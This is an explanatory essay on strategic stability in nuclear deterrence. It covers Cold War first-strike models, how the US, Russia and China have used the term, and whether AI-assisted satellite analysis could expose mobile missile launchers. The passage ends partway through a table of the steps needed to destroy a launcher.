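# Strategic stability and artificial intelligence: the narrow and broad meanings, and the risks to nuclear crises and arms races

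## How nuclear forces can make a crisis or an arms race worse

In nuclear strategy, the narrow meaning of strategic stability is a relationship between nuclear-armed states in which neither has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up its nuclear forces (arms-race stability). Governments also use the term more broadly, for peace between nuclear powers or for good relations among them.

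The idea of strategic stability took shape in the late 1950s, when American analysts feared that the United States and the Soviet Union might end up in a nuclear war that neither wanted. Artificial intelligence has revived interest in it. Software that searches satellite images for missile launchers or analyzes data from warning sensors could change how safe nuclear forces are and how safe their owners think they are. Some analysts also worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. A government that expected a rival to build either one first might fear for its nuclear deterrent well before anyone could threaten even one of its submarines. These worries draw on an older argument that the way a country builds and bases its weapons can make war more likely.

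### First strikes, second strikes and the weapons that survive

A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces: missile silos, bomber bases, submarines and the systems that command them. Strategists call attacks on these targets, rather than on cities, counterforce. A second strike is retaliation with whatever survives. Survivability is the likelihood that nuclear forces remain usable after an attack on them. Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, is the condition in which each side can devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike.

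Under that definition, two countries could each own thousands of warheads and still fall short of MAD if they kept them on bombers at a handful of airfields, because either could destroy the other only by striking first. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling compared this to a gunfight in the Old West, where either man could kill the other and so both had reason to draw early. Neither would gain by drawing early if both were sure to live long enough to shoot back with steady aim. Schelling concluded that a planner who assumes the enemy will strike first should count the weapons that would be left afterwards. By that measure, 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a one-in-ten chance of survival.

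Schelling argued that a missile too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city gives its owner no reason to fire first, while one accurate enough to destroy other missiles does, because it loses most of its use once the enemy has launched. He thought the US Navy had to look hard for ways to detect Soviet submarines, but he hoped none existed, since Soviet leaders confident in their submarines would have one less reason to attack. He compared mutual deterrence to an exchange of hostages, in which each side holds the other's population.

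American policy moved in the same direction, partly because of cost. Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, spent most of a year studying every kind of programme that might limit the damage from a Soviet attack, from interceptors to fallout shelters. According to his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, he found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such investment with a larger attack, for less than the investment cost the United States. Officials then put more weight on a secure second strike and less on limiting damage.

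### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In 1956 Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a think tank funded by the US Air Force, advised the Air Force to protect its bombers by getting them off the ground within minutes of an alarm. By October 1957 the commander of the bomber force was placing up to a third of it on fifteen-minute alert. Wohlstetter knew that crews who respond to ambiguous evidence will also respond to false alarms, so he proposed that they fly to a set point and continue only if they received a special order. This did not reassure the Soviet government, and in April 1958 its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, seized on a press report that bombers had taken off in response to meteorites and birds. He imagined American and Soviet air fleets sighting each other over the Arctic and each concluding that the other had started a war. *Keynes Goes Nuclear*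 (Wilson 2019), a history of the idea of stability, places Schelling's work against this background.

Schelling's paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may think that the other is about to, or that the other expects him to, and so on. The householder may then kill, in self-defence, a man who was ready to leave. The same fear could start a war between two nuclear powers that had no other reason to fight.

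The chapter's analysis does not support the simplest version of that story. Schelling first imagined two rational players with full information. Each values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, suffering one at −0.5 and a simultaneous exchange at 0. Each also has some chance, known to both, of attacking through madness, error or accident. With a 20 per cent chance on each side, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so neither chooses to attack, and fear of the other's fear adds nothing to the original 20 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance on each side, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. With these payoffs, the players switch from waiting to attacking at 50 per cent, without a small fear gradually growing into a large one. In general, the threshold is 1 minus the value of a successful surprise attack, so the more such an attack is worth, the less suspicion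 it takes to trigger one.

The spiral returns when the players are nervous or depend on imperfect warning systems. A radar crew can miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and for a given budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid of attack will tell its crews to raise the alarm on less evidence. That makes a mistaken launch more likely, and the other government has to take this into account, usually by telling its own crews to do the same. Each step is sensible, but both countries end up in more danger. They would do better to agree on less easily triggered systems, but Schelling saw that an inspector who can examine a radar still cannot check how long a government will wait in an emergency to be sure. He also noted that some technical improvements to warning systems could leave both sides with more false alarms.

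Wilson argues that many later writers were wrong to read this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. A strict prisoner's dilemma would make nuclear war almost inevitable. Schelling, who had trained as a Keynesian economist, drew instead on models in which national income may or may not settle down after a shock. On this reading, deterrence is more stable the larger the shock it can absorb. Wilson also contends that Wohlstetter and others had already worked out their plans for basing weapons when they attached the idea of stability to them. That is a good reason to be wary of policies defended in the name of stability, but it doesn't undermine the reasoning about warning systems.

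### How likely must an attack be before striking first looks better?

A simpler model, invented for illustration, compares the expected damage from striking first and from waiting. A government in a crisis believes that the other side will attack with probability p. If it strikes first, it expects to suffer damage F from the enemy forces that survive. If it waits, it suffers damage S if the other side attacks and none otherwise, so its expected damage is p × S. Striking first looks better when F is less than p × S, or equivalently when p is greater than F/S.

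Suppose S is 100. If the enemy's forces are secure, striking them first barely reduces the damage, so F might be 95. Leaders would then have to be at least 95 per cent sure that an attack was coming before they had reason to strike first. If a first strike would destroy most of the enemy's retaliatory forces, F might be 40 and the threshold would fall to 40 per cent. Leaders who thought an attack was only 50 per cent likely would then have enough reason to start a nuclear war.

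A government's threshold for attacking depends on how well its rival's weapons would survive. A country that leaves its missiles exposed makes its rival quicker to attack. If the country understands this, it has more reason to expect an attack and to attack early itself.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, had worked out a fuller version by the end of the 1950s. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) calls the threshold the "critical risk" and includes a term for the expected outcome if nobody launches an all-out attack. Suppose a government is losing a conventional war and expects a cost of 20 even without a nuclear exchange. The threshold becomes (F − 20)/(S − 20). It falls only from 95 to about 94 per cent if the other side's forces are secure, but from 40 to 25 per cent if they are vulnerable. Conventional losses are therefore far more dangerous when a first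 strike seems likely to work.

Ellsberg used the scheme to criticise a proposal to put slow, unprotected missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could destroy them in a surprise attack, so they would add almost nothing to American retaliation. But they would make an American first strike much worse for the Soviet Union. In the terms used here, F stays near 95 while S rises to, say, 150, and the Soviet threshold falls to 63 per cent. Although meant to deter the Soviet leadership, the missiles would have made it more likely to attack out of fear.

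Ellsberg presented his scheme only as a way to ask useful questions and roughly test answers, and the cruder version needs at least as much caution. It treats p as a known number, but leaders have to guess it under strain and can raise it by their own preparations. It allows only two choices, but leaders can also talk, raise the alert, move their weapons out of harm's way or launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. It also assumes that a leader would accept the certainty of 40 as readily as a 40 per cent chance of 100, but many people would rather gamble on peace than begin the catastrophe themselves. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, studied games that are completely stable even though striking first carries an advantage, so such an advantage is dangerous but far from enough to predict war.

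The model's most serious omission concerns the weaker side. A small nuclear power cannot hope to disarm a large one, so F is about as great as S, the threshold is close to 100 per cent, and in the model it waits. But if its leaders expect to lose their few weapons within hours, they may prefer to use one or two while they can. James Acton, who works on nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, points out in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013) that a frightened state could use nuclear weapons on a limited scale to scare its opponent into backing down, rather than to limit damage. He thought this much more likely than a massive disarming attack, since only Russia came close to being able to launch one against the United States.

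### The same fear in an arms race

Vulnerable forces also give a government a reason to build more warheads. Suppose its planners want 100 warheads to survive any first strike. If they expect 20 per cent to survive, they need 100/0.20, or 500. If an enemy's new technology cuts the expected share to 5 per cent, they need 100/0.05, or 2,000. The arsenal quadruples even though their aims have not changed, and the rival government can only guess at the purpose of the 1,500 extra warheads. If those warheads are accurate enough to threaten the rival's own missiles, it has to repeat the calculation for its own forces.

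The calculation assumes that the surviving share stays fixed as the arsenal grows. That may hold if the attacker can find nearly everything and has more than enough weapons, but it fails if the attacker has to use scarce missiles on each target. Schelling gave an example in which each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one missile on the ground, and the defender needs about 100 left to retaliate. The attacker then needs slightly more than 200 missiles against 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. Under those conditions, larger arsenals on both sides make a successful first strike harder and cheating on a treaty less rewarding. Schelling thought the example too simplified to be a strong argument for arms races, but he used it to show that disarmament does not automatically bring stability.

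*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988), a RAND study from near the end of the Cold War, reached a similar view of the real arsenals. Much like the F/S model, it compared how a side would fare by striking first with how it would fare by waiting and risking an enemy strike, and it found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of the day. It warned that cutting numbers alone would do little good and might do harm, because the types of weapon and how each side bases them matter more than the totals. The arithmetic above supports this. Raising the surviving share from 5 to 20 per cent, for instance by moving warheads from exposed bases to submarines, helps the defender as much as 1,500 new warheads would, without enlarging the arsenal the other side faces.

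### One definition for minutes and for years

Acton argues that crisis instability and arms-race instability are the same phenomenon at different speeds. He covers both with one definition, under which a deterrent relationship is stable if neither party has, or thinks it has, an incentive to change its force posture out of concern that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Force posture here includes how many weapons a state has, where it keeps them, how ready they are, and whether it fires them. A government that fears a first strike can respond in several ways, which Acton sorts by how long they take.

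| Time needed | Possible response | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds to days | Use nuclear weapons | No actual case. Soviet war plans in the 1960s relied on pre-emption, that is, on striking an enemy who seemed about to strike. |
| Hours or days | Raise alert levels and disperse forces | In October 1969, during a border crisis, China's defence minister Lin Biao ordered a nuclear alert, fearing an imminent Soviet attack. |
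| Months or years | Deploy or move existing weapons | In 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev decided to send missiles to Cuba, in part because he had learned that Washington had examined a first-strike plan the summer before. |
| Years | Build more weapons or new types | Also in 1962, Khrushchev authorised a major build-up of long-range forces, apparently with survivability as an important motive. |

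The evidence is thinnest for the dangers at the top of the table. Fear of an enemy first strike has never led anyone to use a nuclear weapon, so the most alarming part of the theory rests on war plans and reasoning. The superpowers might have made their forces safe enough to prevent such use, or leaders might be more reluctant than the theory implies. It is hard to tell which, because there are no cases of such use to study. Further down, the table lists decisions that people did make, though usually from mixed motives, and several of these created new dangers. Missiles that leave their garrisons are harder to destroy, but they are also easier to launch by accident or without authority, and an opponent may see their departure as preparation for an attack. The missiles that Khrushchev sent to Cuba led to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

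Acton's definition of crisis instability is narrower than the usual one, which counts any incentive to use nuclear weapons first. It excludes cases where a state fires a nuclear weapon because it is losing a conventional war. He gives two reasons for excluding them. First, the remedies differ. Survivable forces, robust command systems and crisis hotlines help reduce fear of a first strike, while a conventional imbalance calls for conventional arms or arms control. Second, efforts to address the two problems can conflict. Some American strategists want adversaries to fear a disarming strike because they think a frightened adversary will not start a war or try nuclear blackmail, and they accept a higher risk of pre-emption as a result. A definition that includes every motive for first use obscures this trade-off.

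Critics object that states do not behave as the theory predicts. David Yost observed that the Soviet Union kept building through the 1970s, well after it could retaliate against any American attack. Acton replies that fear of a first strike was never supposed to be the only reason to build, and that a better test is whether governments *start* building when they doubt that their forces would survive. The Soviet Union did so in the early 1960s. The reply works, but it makes the theory more modest, because secure forces remove only one motive for an arms race and a government with other motives may keep building.

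Neither the United States nor Schelling ever pursued stability single-mindedly. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, describes a memo that Schelling wrote for President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Schelling advised that any use of nuclear weapons should serve to frighten Soviet leaders with the risk of general war, and that destroying the target was incidental. Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, later dismissed such schemes, arguing that three weapons would bring six in reply, six would bring twelve, and eventually someone would decide to take the advantages of a first strike. Gavin sees a contradiction between trying to make accidental war less likely and using the risk of it as a threat. Both ideas shaped American strategy, so a government that declares an interest in stability may also be relying on some instability to threaten its rivals.

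### Hardware, perception and the command system

Much Cold War analysis of these questions focused on equipment: how hard the silos were, how accurate the missiles were and how good the interceptors were. Analysts did this at least partly because they could quantify equipment. Acton calls the stability that depends on equipment first-strike stability, and treats it as necessary but not sufficient for crisis stability, which also depends on what leaders believe, how frightened they are, how good their advice is and whether they can reach the other side. Kent and colleagues use the term differently. They say first-strike stability exists when neither superpower *perceives* the other as motivated to strike first in a crisis, a definition that already includes psychology. Acton's division is more useful because it separates two things that can go wrong independently.

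In the F/S model, a leader's mistaken beliefs can make a crisis worse even when the equipment stays the same. Suppose that both countries have submarines nobody can find, so that the true threshold is 95 per cent. A leader who wrongly believes his navy can track the other side's boats will act on a threshold of 40 per cent. If a false report persuades him that an attack is under way, he will act on a p close to 1. Ordinary military routine can add to the strain. The summary of *Crisis Stability in the Twenty-First Century*, a paper from the research centre CISSM at the University of Maryland, notes that military preparations for a possible war may work against the political effort to prevent it, and that commanders want surprise and decisive results early.

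In the early Cold War, only nuclear weapons could plausibly destroy other nuclear weapons before launch. By 2013, as Acton observed, some governments feared that precise conventional missiles could destroy some of their nuclear weapons before launch and that missile defences could intercept those that survived. He therefore treats any conventional weapon that could destroy an opponent's nuclear forces, or its ability to operate them, as relevant to strategic stability.

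That ability rests on nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars then track the missile. Command posts, some underground and some in aircraft, receive the data and give leaders an assessment. Cable, satellite and radio links carry orders to silos, bombers and submarines, with spare routes in case some fail. People run all of this under procedures that settle who may order a launch, how a crew checks that an order is genuine, and what happens if the head of government is dead or out of reach. An enemy can attack NC3's hardware, and even a submarine that no enemy can find is of little use for retaliation if no order can reach it. Leaders also use NC3 to estimate p. If a satellite fails or a cable is cut during a crisis, the cause may be a technical fault or the start of an attack, and the people in the command post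 may have only minutes to decide which.

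## What governments have meant by strategic stability since 1990

In June 1990 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev issued a joint statement in Washington on future arms talks. McDowell's *Stability by Any Other Name*, a comparison of Russian and American official documents, calls it the first use of the term "strategic stability" that both governments accepted. The Soviet and American negotiators meant something fairly technical by the term. Since then, officials in Washington, Moscow and Beijing have all kept using it and have included more and more in its meaning.

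### The 1990 statement and the treaty behind it

In 1990, Bush and Gorbachev described strategic stability through the agreements they wanted, without formally defining it (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). These agreements would make forces more survivable, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike and set an "appropriate relationship" between offensive and defensive weapons. The two leaders also promised to put fewer warheads on each missile, and specifically mentioned heavy missiles and land-based missiles with several warheads that can each hit a different target.

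For the same total number of warheads, shooting first can be an advantage if each missile carries many warheads but not if each carries only one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two countries each have 1,000 warheads on missiles in silos, and that an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. If every missile carries ten warheads, each country has 100 silos, and the attacker can destroy them all with 200 warheads and keep 800. If every missile carries one warhead, each country has 1,000 silos, and the attacker would use its whole arsenal to destroy 500 of them while the other 500 missiles survived.

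Bush and Gorbachev also agreed to exchange figures every January on planned changes in their arsenals, and to look for ways to prevent a nuclear war caused by accident, miscalculation, terrorism or "unexpected technological breakthrough". They did not specify a technology, but a new way of finding submarines would qualify.

The idea of a balance between offence and defence goes back to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (the ABM Treaty) of 1972. In its preamble, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that limiting missile defences would help to curb the race in offensive arms and would lower the risk of nuclear war. The US State Department's article-by-article explanation of the treaty identified this passage as part of its rationale. The two claims correspond to arms-race stability and crisis stability, and rest on the same reasoning. Interceptors that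 could not stop an attack by 1,000 warheads might stop most of the few dozen left after a first strike. A country with such interceptors therefore has more to gain by striking first, and its rival has a reason to build more warheads to get through. The claim about the arms race is hard to reconcile with the continued Soviet build-up of the 1970s, although nobody can say how much larger that build-up would have been without the treaty.

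Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin were still using the term in this way ten years after the Washington summit. In the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Principles of Strategic Stability* (2000), they called the ABM Treaty "a cornerstone of strategic stability" and agreed that offensive and defensive arms had to be considered together. They also noted a growing threat from the spread of missiles to other countries, and left room to revise the treaty in response. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. In June 2021, Joe Biden and Putin issued their own statement on strategic stability, reproduced in Armenpress' *Russian, U.S. President issue joint statement on strategic stability*. Their shared goals were predictability, a lower risk of armed conflicts and a reduced threat of nuclear war. Reducing the risk of armed conflicts is a much broader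 goal than removing incentives to strike first.

### Three senses, and one relationship that fits some of them

Edward Warner represented the US defence secretary in the talks on New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. He observed that people use "strategic stability" in three ways. The table applies his list, which Acton reports, to US-Russian relations during the war in Ukraine.

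| Warner's sense | What it requires | The United States and Russia during the war in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowest | No incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up nuclear forces | Mostly met in a crisis, since both almost certainly have enough survivable weapons to retaliate. More doubtful for arms racing, since no treaty now limits their long-range forces. |
| Broader | No armed conflict between nuclear-armed states | Met, since Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and American and Russian forces are not fighting each other. |
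| Broadest | A regional or global order in which states enjoy peaceful and harmonious relations | Not met. |

A Russian official who says the war has damaged strategic stability may therefore agree on every fact with an American analyst who says it hasn't. The senses can also affect each other. Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov warned in Kommersant's *Сергей Рябков* that the danger of a head-on clash between NATO and Russia was growing. Such a clash would end stability in the second sense and severely strain it in the first.

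Secure arsenals may even make leaders more willing to consider conventional war, since they have less to fear from a border war if they are sure that nobody will use nuclear weapons. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Acton quotes, wrote that if security depends partly on the danger of war by accident, "too much stability could make the world safe for coercion and violence". Jervis doubted that arms control could work that well, because the danger of escalation would never fall close to zero.

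### The phrase in Washington

In 2013 Acton judged the United States the most consistent of the governments that regularly used the term. The Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review uses "stable", "stability" and "instability" 49 times in its main text, usually in connection with first-strike incentives. For example, the administration planned to leave only one warhead on each American land-based missile, much as Bush and Gorbachev had proposed. The review sometimes used the term more loosely, as when it argued that ratifying the nuclear test ban would strengthen strategic stability by making nuclear weapons less prominent in other countries' defence plans, which has little to do with fear of a first strike.

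The term's meaning has since broadened much further. The White House's *2025 National Security Strategy* (2025) calls for diplomacy to restore "conditions of strategic stability across the Eurasian landmass", and gives strategic stability with Russia as one reason to end the fighting in Ukraine. Pavel Baev, in a commentary for the Brookings Institution, noted that the strategy does not mention Russia's strategic nuclear arsenal. Strategic stability here seems to mean an orderly relationship between Russia and its neighbours. But a presidential strategy is a political document, and nuclear planners in the same government may well still use the narrow meaning.

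### The phrase in Moscow

Acton complained that Russian officials used "strategic stability" like filler for cracks in a wall. McDowell shows how much they have included in the term. In 2011 the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told the United Nations that further nuclear cuts depended on progress on missile defence, long-range conventional weapons, weapons in space and imbalances in conventional forces. Missile defences and accurate conventional missiles could help an enemy disarm Russia, so the narrow theory covers them. An imbalance in tanks and infantry matters instead because Russia might lose a conventional war.

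Russia's Military Doctrine of 2010 is harder to interpret. It lists attempts to destabilize states and regions "and to undermine strategic stability" among the main military dangers facing the country. Acton thought this closest to Warner's second sense, the absence of war between nuclear powers. McDowell suspects that it refers to the "colour revolutions", the uprisings in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2003 and 2005 that weakened Russian influence there. The 2014 doctrine often uses "global and regional stability" where the earlier one used "strategic stability", and it adds the hostile use of information technology to the list of dangers. McDowell treats the two phrases as interchangeable and infers that control over information has become part of strategic stability for Moscow. That inference is weak, because drafters who wanted to keep the old meaning could have kept the old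 words. He has better evidence in Russia's foreign-policy concept of 2016, which accepts further nuclear cuts only if they take into account all factors affecting global strategic stability, "without exception".

China and Russia set out a shared list of such factors in May 2025 in their *Joint Statement on Global Strategic Stability* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Thomas Schelling would have recognized much of it. The two governments objected to missiles with short flight times near their borders, to preparations for disarming strikes, and to interceptors that could stop a retaliation weakened by such a strike. They singled out Golden Dome, the American plan for a very large missile shield. But they also objected to the expansion of alliances near other nuclear powers, and demanded "equal and indivisible security", the principle that no state should make itself safer at the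 expense of others.

In 1990, Bush and Gorbachev expected arms reductions to produce strategic stability. China and Russia later reversed that order, describing arms control as only one element of a wider effort that should rest on strategic stability and respect for each side's core interests. On that view, almost any serious political quarrel can be a reason to postpone arms talks. Ryabkov took this position in Kommersant's *Рябков напомнил о необходимости привлечь Британию и Францию к переговорам по ДСНВ* (2026), saying that a dialogue on strategic stability would require far-reaching improvements in the whole American approach to Russia.

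### The phrase in Beijing

Chinese scholars long debated whether the concept applied to China's relationship with the United States. In much of the literature that Acton describes, they treat balance (*pingheng*) and symmetry (*duicheng*) as essential to strategic stability, and conclude that the classic theory does not apply to two such unequal powers. The narrow definition does not require equality, because a country with 50 missiles that nobody can find can deter one with 5,000 warheads. But a small force has less margin for error, and its owner must worry more about whether the stronger side is working to remove it. Despite the scholars' doubts, Chinese officials regularly insisted that disarmament should promote "international strategic stability", without making clear what they meant.

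In May 2026, according to Xinhua's *New vision charts course for China, U.S. to get along*, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in Beijing that "constructive strategic stability" meant cooperation as the mainstay, moderate competition, manageable differences and the promise of peace. This definition does not mention nuclear weapons, so the old objection about unequal arsenals no longer arises. Analysts in CNA's *‘Constructive strategic stability’* understood it as an offer of long-term competition within limits. One analyst, Li Yaqi of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, added that whoever names a relationship sets its terms.

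American officials left the phrase out of their first account of the meeting but adopted it within days, with a different emphasis. The Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* reported that the White House described a relationship of strategic stability based on "fairness and reciprocity" and presented new boards for trade and investment as the cornerstone of the agreement. In 2000 the cornerstone had been a treaty on missile defence. Xi and Trump repeated the formula in Washington in September 2026, adding "respect", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026).

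Putin joined them at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), committed the three presidents to "maintaining strategic stability and international security", again without a definition. It covered United Nations reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials before turning to nuclear war, which the presidents agreed must never be fought. They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) called the declaration symbolic and noted that the leaders had set no timetable, announced no arms-control talks and left out the wars in Ukraine and Iran.

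The shared phrase had settled little. The next day, Ryabkov welcomed the declaration as a common denominator but saw no grounds to expect formal negotiations soon, according to Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*. He said that nuclear risks could not be separated from all the other factors that affect strategic stability, and that it would be rash to think of security in nuclear terms alone.

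### Stability as restraint

Warner's broadest sense requires harmony, which rivals rarely achieve. A more modest version of the broad sense requires only restraint, with each state forgoing some advantages it could pursue, accepting limits on its own forces or conduct, and expecting its rivals to do the same. Under the ABM Treaty, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union each gave up trying to defend their whole territory against missiles, on condition that the other did too. They did not have to trust or like each other, but each had to believe that the other would keep to the limits for as long as it did so itself. Such restraint can also extend beyond nuclear weapons, for instance to space or AI.

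The end of New START on 5 February 2026 shows how this differs from the narrow sense. In September 2025 Putin had offered to observe the treaty's main numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea but gave no definite answer, and in January he said he could get a better agreement that included China, as Kommersant reported. When Putin offered in October 2026 to return to talks, Moscow still had no reply to its proposals, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026).

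The treaty's expiry did not make either side's submarines easier to find, so a first strike was no more attractive on 6 February than on 4 February. But each government had lost a legal assurance about the other's future forces. Over several years, that loss could also weaken stability in the narrow sense, because cautious planners who don't know how many warheads they will face tend to assume a high number.

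Xi's references to moderate competition and manageable differences could also describe a relationship of restraint. But his four-part definition does not name any advantage that either government would give up, so it is hard to tell whether it calls for restraint or only courtesy.

### Do wars start because of force posture?

Some critics reject the narrow concept because they think it misunderstands why countries fight. Albert Wohlstetter helped develop the case for protected bombers in the 1950s, but in 1988 he and Stephen Prowse argued that strategic stability rests on the mistaken belief that one country attacks another mainly because it misjudges whether the other is going to attack. David Yost has objected that supporters of the concept treat the characteristics of weapons as decisive in choices between war and peace. Acton, who quotes all three, agrees that the main causes of war are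 political, economic or ideological, but denies that anyone claimed otherwise. Supporters of the narrow concept hold only that when relations have already broken down, for whatever reason, nobody should feel pressed to use nuclear weapons out of fear that someone else will do so first.

This answers the objection logically, but it also means that a government could secure every missile and submarine without addressing the quarrel that might lead to war. The importance of the narrow concept therefore depends on how likely fear of a first strike is to start a nuclear war.

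Yost also argues that the Soviet leadership never accepted mutual vulnerability as a goal. Soviet planners prepared to fight a nuclear war and limit the damage from it, so a shared theory of crisis stability cannot explain why the two sides never went to war. He credits the division of the world into two blocs and a deep fear of nuclear war on both sides. Acton thinks the same evidence shows why crisis stability mattered. Soviet leaders tended to assume that the Americans thought as they did, and Soviet doctrine gave them reason to pre-empt an attack they believed was coming, so it was especially important for them to believe that the United States saw no advantage in striking first. In his view, fear of nuclear war could restrain both sides because neither saw a first strike as a way to escape the worst of it.

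Acton's reply is strongest for steps that a country can take alone. A submarine that the enemy cannot find reduces the temptation to strike first, whatever theory the enemy's generals hold. His reply is weaker for treaties, and he accepts that the Soviet rejection of mutual vulnerability made joint measures harder to negotiate. He credits the ABM Treaty and START I, the first treaty to cut long-range nuclear arms, with a positive but modest effect. The dialogue promised in Shenzhen faces the same difficulty, since Ryabkov and his American counterparts would first have to agree on its subject.

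The political scientist Frank Harvey went further than Yost and argued that the concept had outlived its usefulness. In a passage that Acton quotes, he wrote that economic ties had made large-scale conflict involving the major powers increasingly remote, and that Russian officials were now more inclined to define strategic stability as economic viability than as assured destruction. Russia's later invasion of Ukraine, which badly damaged its trade with the West, is a serious problem for that view and a reason for caution about a definition that rests on trade boards.

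The broad sense is important because it includes politics, which does most to determine p, the probability of an attack in the F/S model. The narrow sense deals mainly with F and S, the damage from striking first and from being struck first. France and Britain both keep nuclear missiles on submarines, but neither plans its forces around a surprise attack by the other, and it probably wouldn't start to if the other's navy became better at tracking submarines. The same improvement could be dangerous between hostile states. Someone who looks only at weapons would miss this difference, as well as the conventional wars and territorial disputes that lead hostile states into nuclear crises.

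The broad sense is much less precise than the narrow one. A planner can work out whether a missile with ten warheads gives either side more reason to shoot first, but there is no comparable test for harmonious relations. China and Russia have said that AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, undermines strategic stability, and under a broad enough definition it is difficult to see what evidence could prove them wrong. Governments can check restraint more easily than harmony, provided that they write the limits down and allow each other to verify them.

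Defining strategic stability as the absence of war also makes it useless for explaining peace, because the claim that stability helps prevent nuclear war becomes true by definition. Historians can debate whether that claim is true if strategic stability instead means that survivable forces remove the incentive to strike first. Acton would have preferred a less grand name, such as "deterrence stability", because the present one suggests a theory that can predict whether countries will get along.

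## Finding mobile missile launchers with AI and satellites

Russia, China and North Korea keep some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks that can leave their bases in a crisis and hide. An enemy that could find all these trucks could hope to destroy them before they fired. Satellites already collect enormous numbers of images, and AI can search them far faster than people can, so some strategists expect missiles on trucks to become much more vulnerable to attack. This would weaken strategic stability in the narrow sense, both in crises and in arms races.

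### Why put a missile on a truck?

The main alternative on land is a silo, a reinforced underground shaft that holds one missile. A silo cannot move and its construction is hard to hide, but it can survive anything except a very close hit. The political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) calculated in *The New Era of Counterforce* that better guidance had removed much of this protection. In 1985 a warhead on an American land-based missile had about a 54 per cent chance of destroying a typical hardened silo, and by 2017 the chance was above 74 per cent. For submarine-launched warheads it rose from 9 to 80 per cent. Two such submarine-launched warheads, at 80 per cent each, would have a 96 per cent chance of destroying the silo if their failures were independent. Planners used to avoid sending several warheads at one silo because dust from the first explosion could wreck the next warhead, but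 Lieber and Press argue that greater accuracy has largely solved this problem.

A missile truck has almost no armour, so it depends on the enemy not knowing where it is. Lieber and Press call this a "fail deadly" strategy. If an adversary learns to find the trucks, a very safe force can become vulnerable almost overnight, and its owner may not realize it. China appears to want some physical protection as well as concealment. In a crisis, it plans to send launchers from their peacetime garrisons to remote protected sites, which works only if the enemy hasn't identified the sites and doesn't catch the launchers on the way.

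North Korea came to rely on truck-mounted missiles for more practical reasons. According to 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026), when the country acquired nuclear weapons, it already had a large force of conventional missiles on road-mobile launchers, while its air force and navy were becoming obsolete. It now has more than 200 launchers for short- and medium-range missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and it has prepared to build many more.

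Mobile launchers are safe only when they are out of their garrisons. The blogger pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep theirs at base in peacetime, where a surprise attack would catch them, so tracking becomes important only after an alert. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) warn in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, a review of five technologies for the Journal of Strategic Studies, that an attacker who sees launchers getting ready to leave may think it has a last chance to destroy them.

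### Six steps to destroying a launcher

Once the launchers are on the road, an attacker has to complete a chain of steps against each one.

| Step | What the attacker must do | What AI can add | What AI cannot supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice an object that could be a launcher | A fast search of radar and optical images | A satellite overhead at the right moment |
| Identify | Tell a launcher from other heavy vehicles and from decoys | A comparison of images, radar echoes and radio signals from the same object | Detail that the sensors did not record |
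| Track | Follow the launcher as it drives, stops and hides | Matching of separate sightings, and a forecast of the route | Sightings inside a tunnel or between satellite passes |
| Target | Choose an aim point and pass it to the weapon | Faster analysis and planning | Permission to attack, or a radio receiver on the missile |
| Strike | Reach the launcher before it has gone too far | Better steering in the last minutes, if the weapon can steer | A shorter flight |
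| Confirm | Find out whether the launcher survived | A quick comparison of images from before and after | A clear view, or time for a second strike |

An attacker who succeeds 99 per cent of the time at each of the first five steps will destroy about 95 per cent of the launchers, since 0.99 to the fifth power is 0.951. To destroy 99 per cent, the attacker would need to succeed about 99.8 per cent of the time at each step. Even excellent software for identifying launchers is therefore of limited use to a country whose satellites often lose sight of them or whose missiles take too long to arrive.

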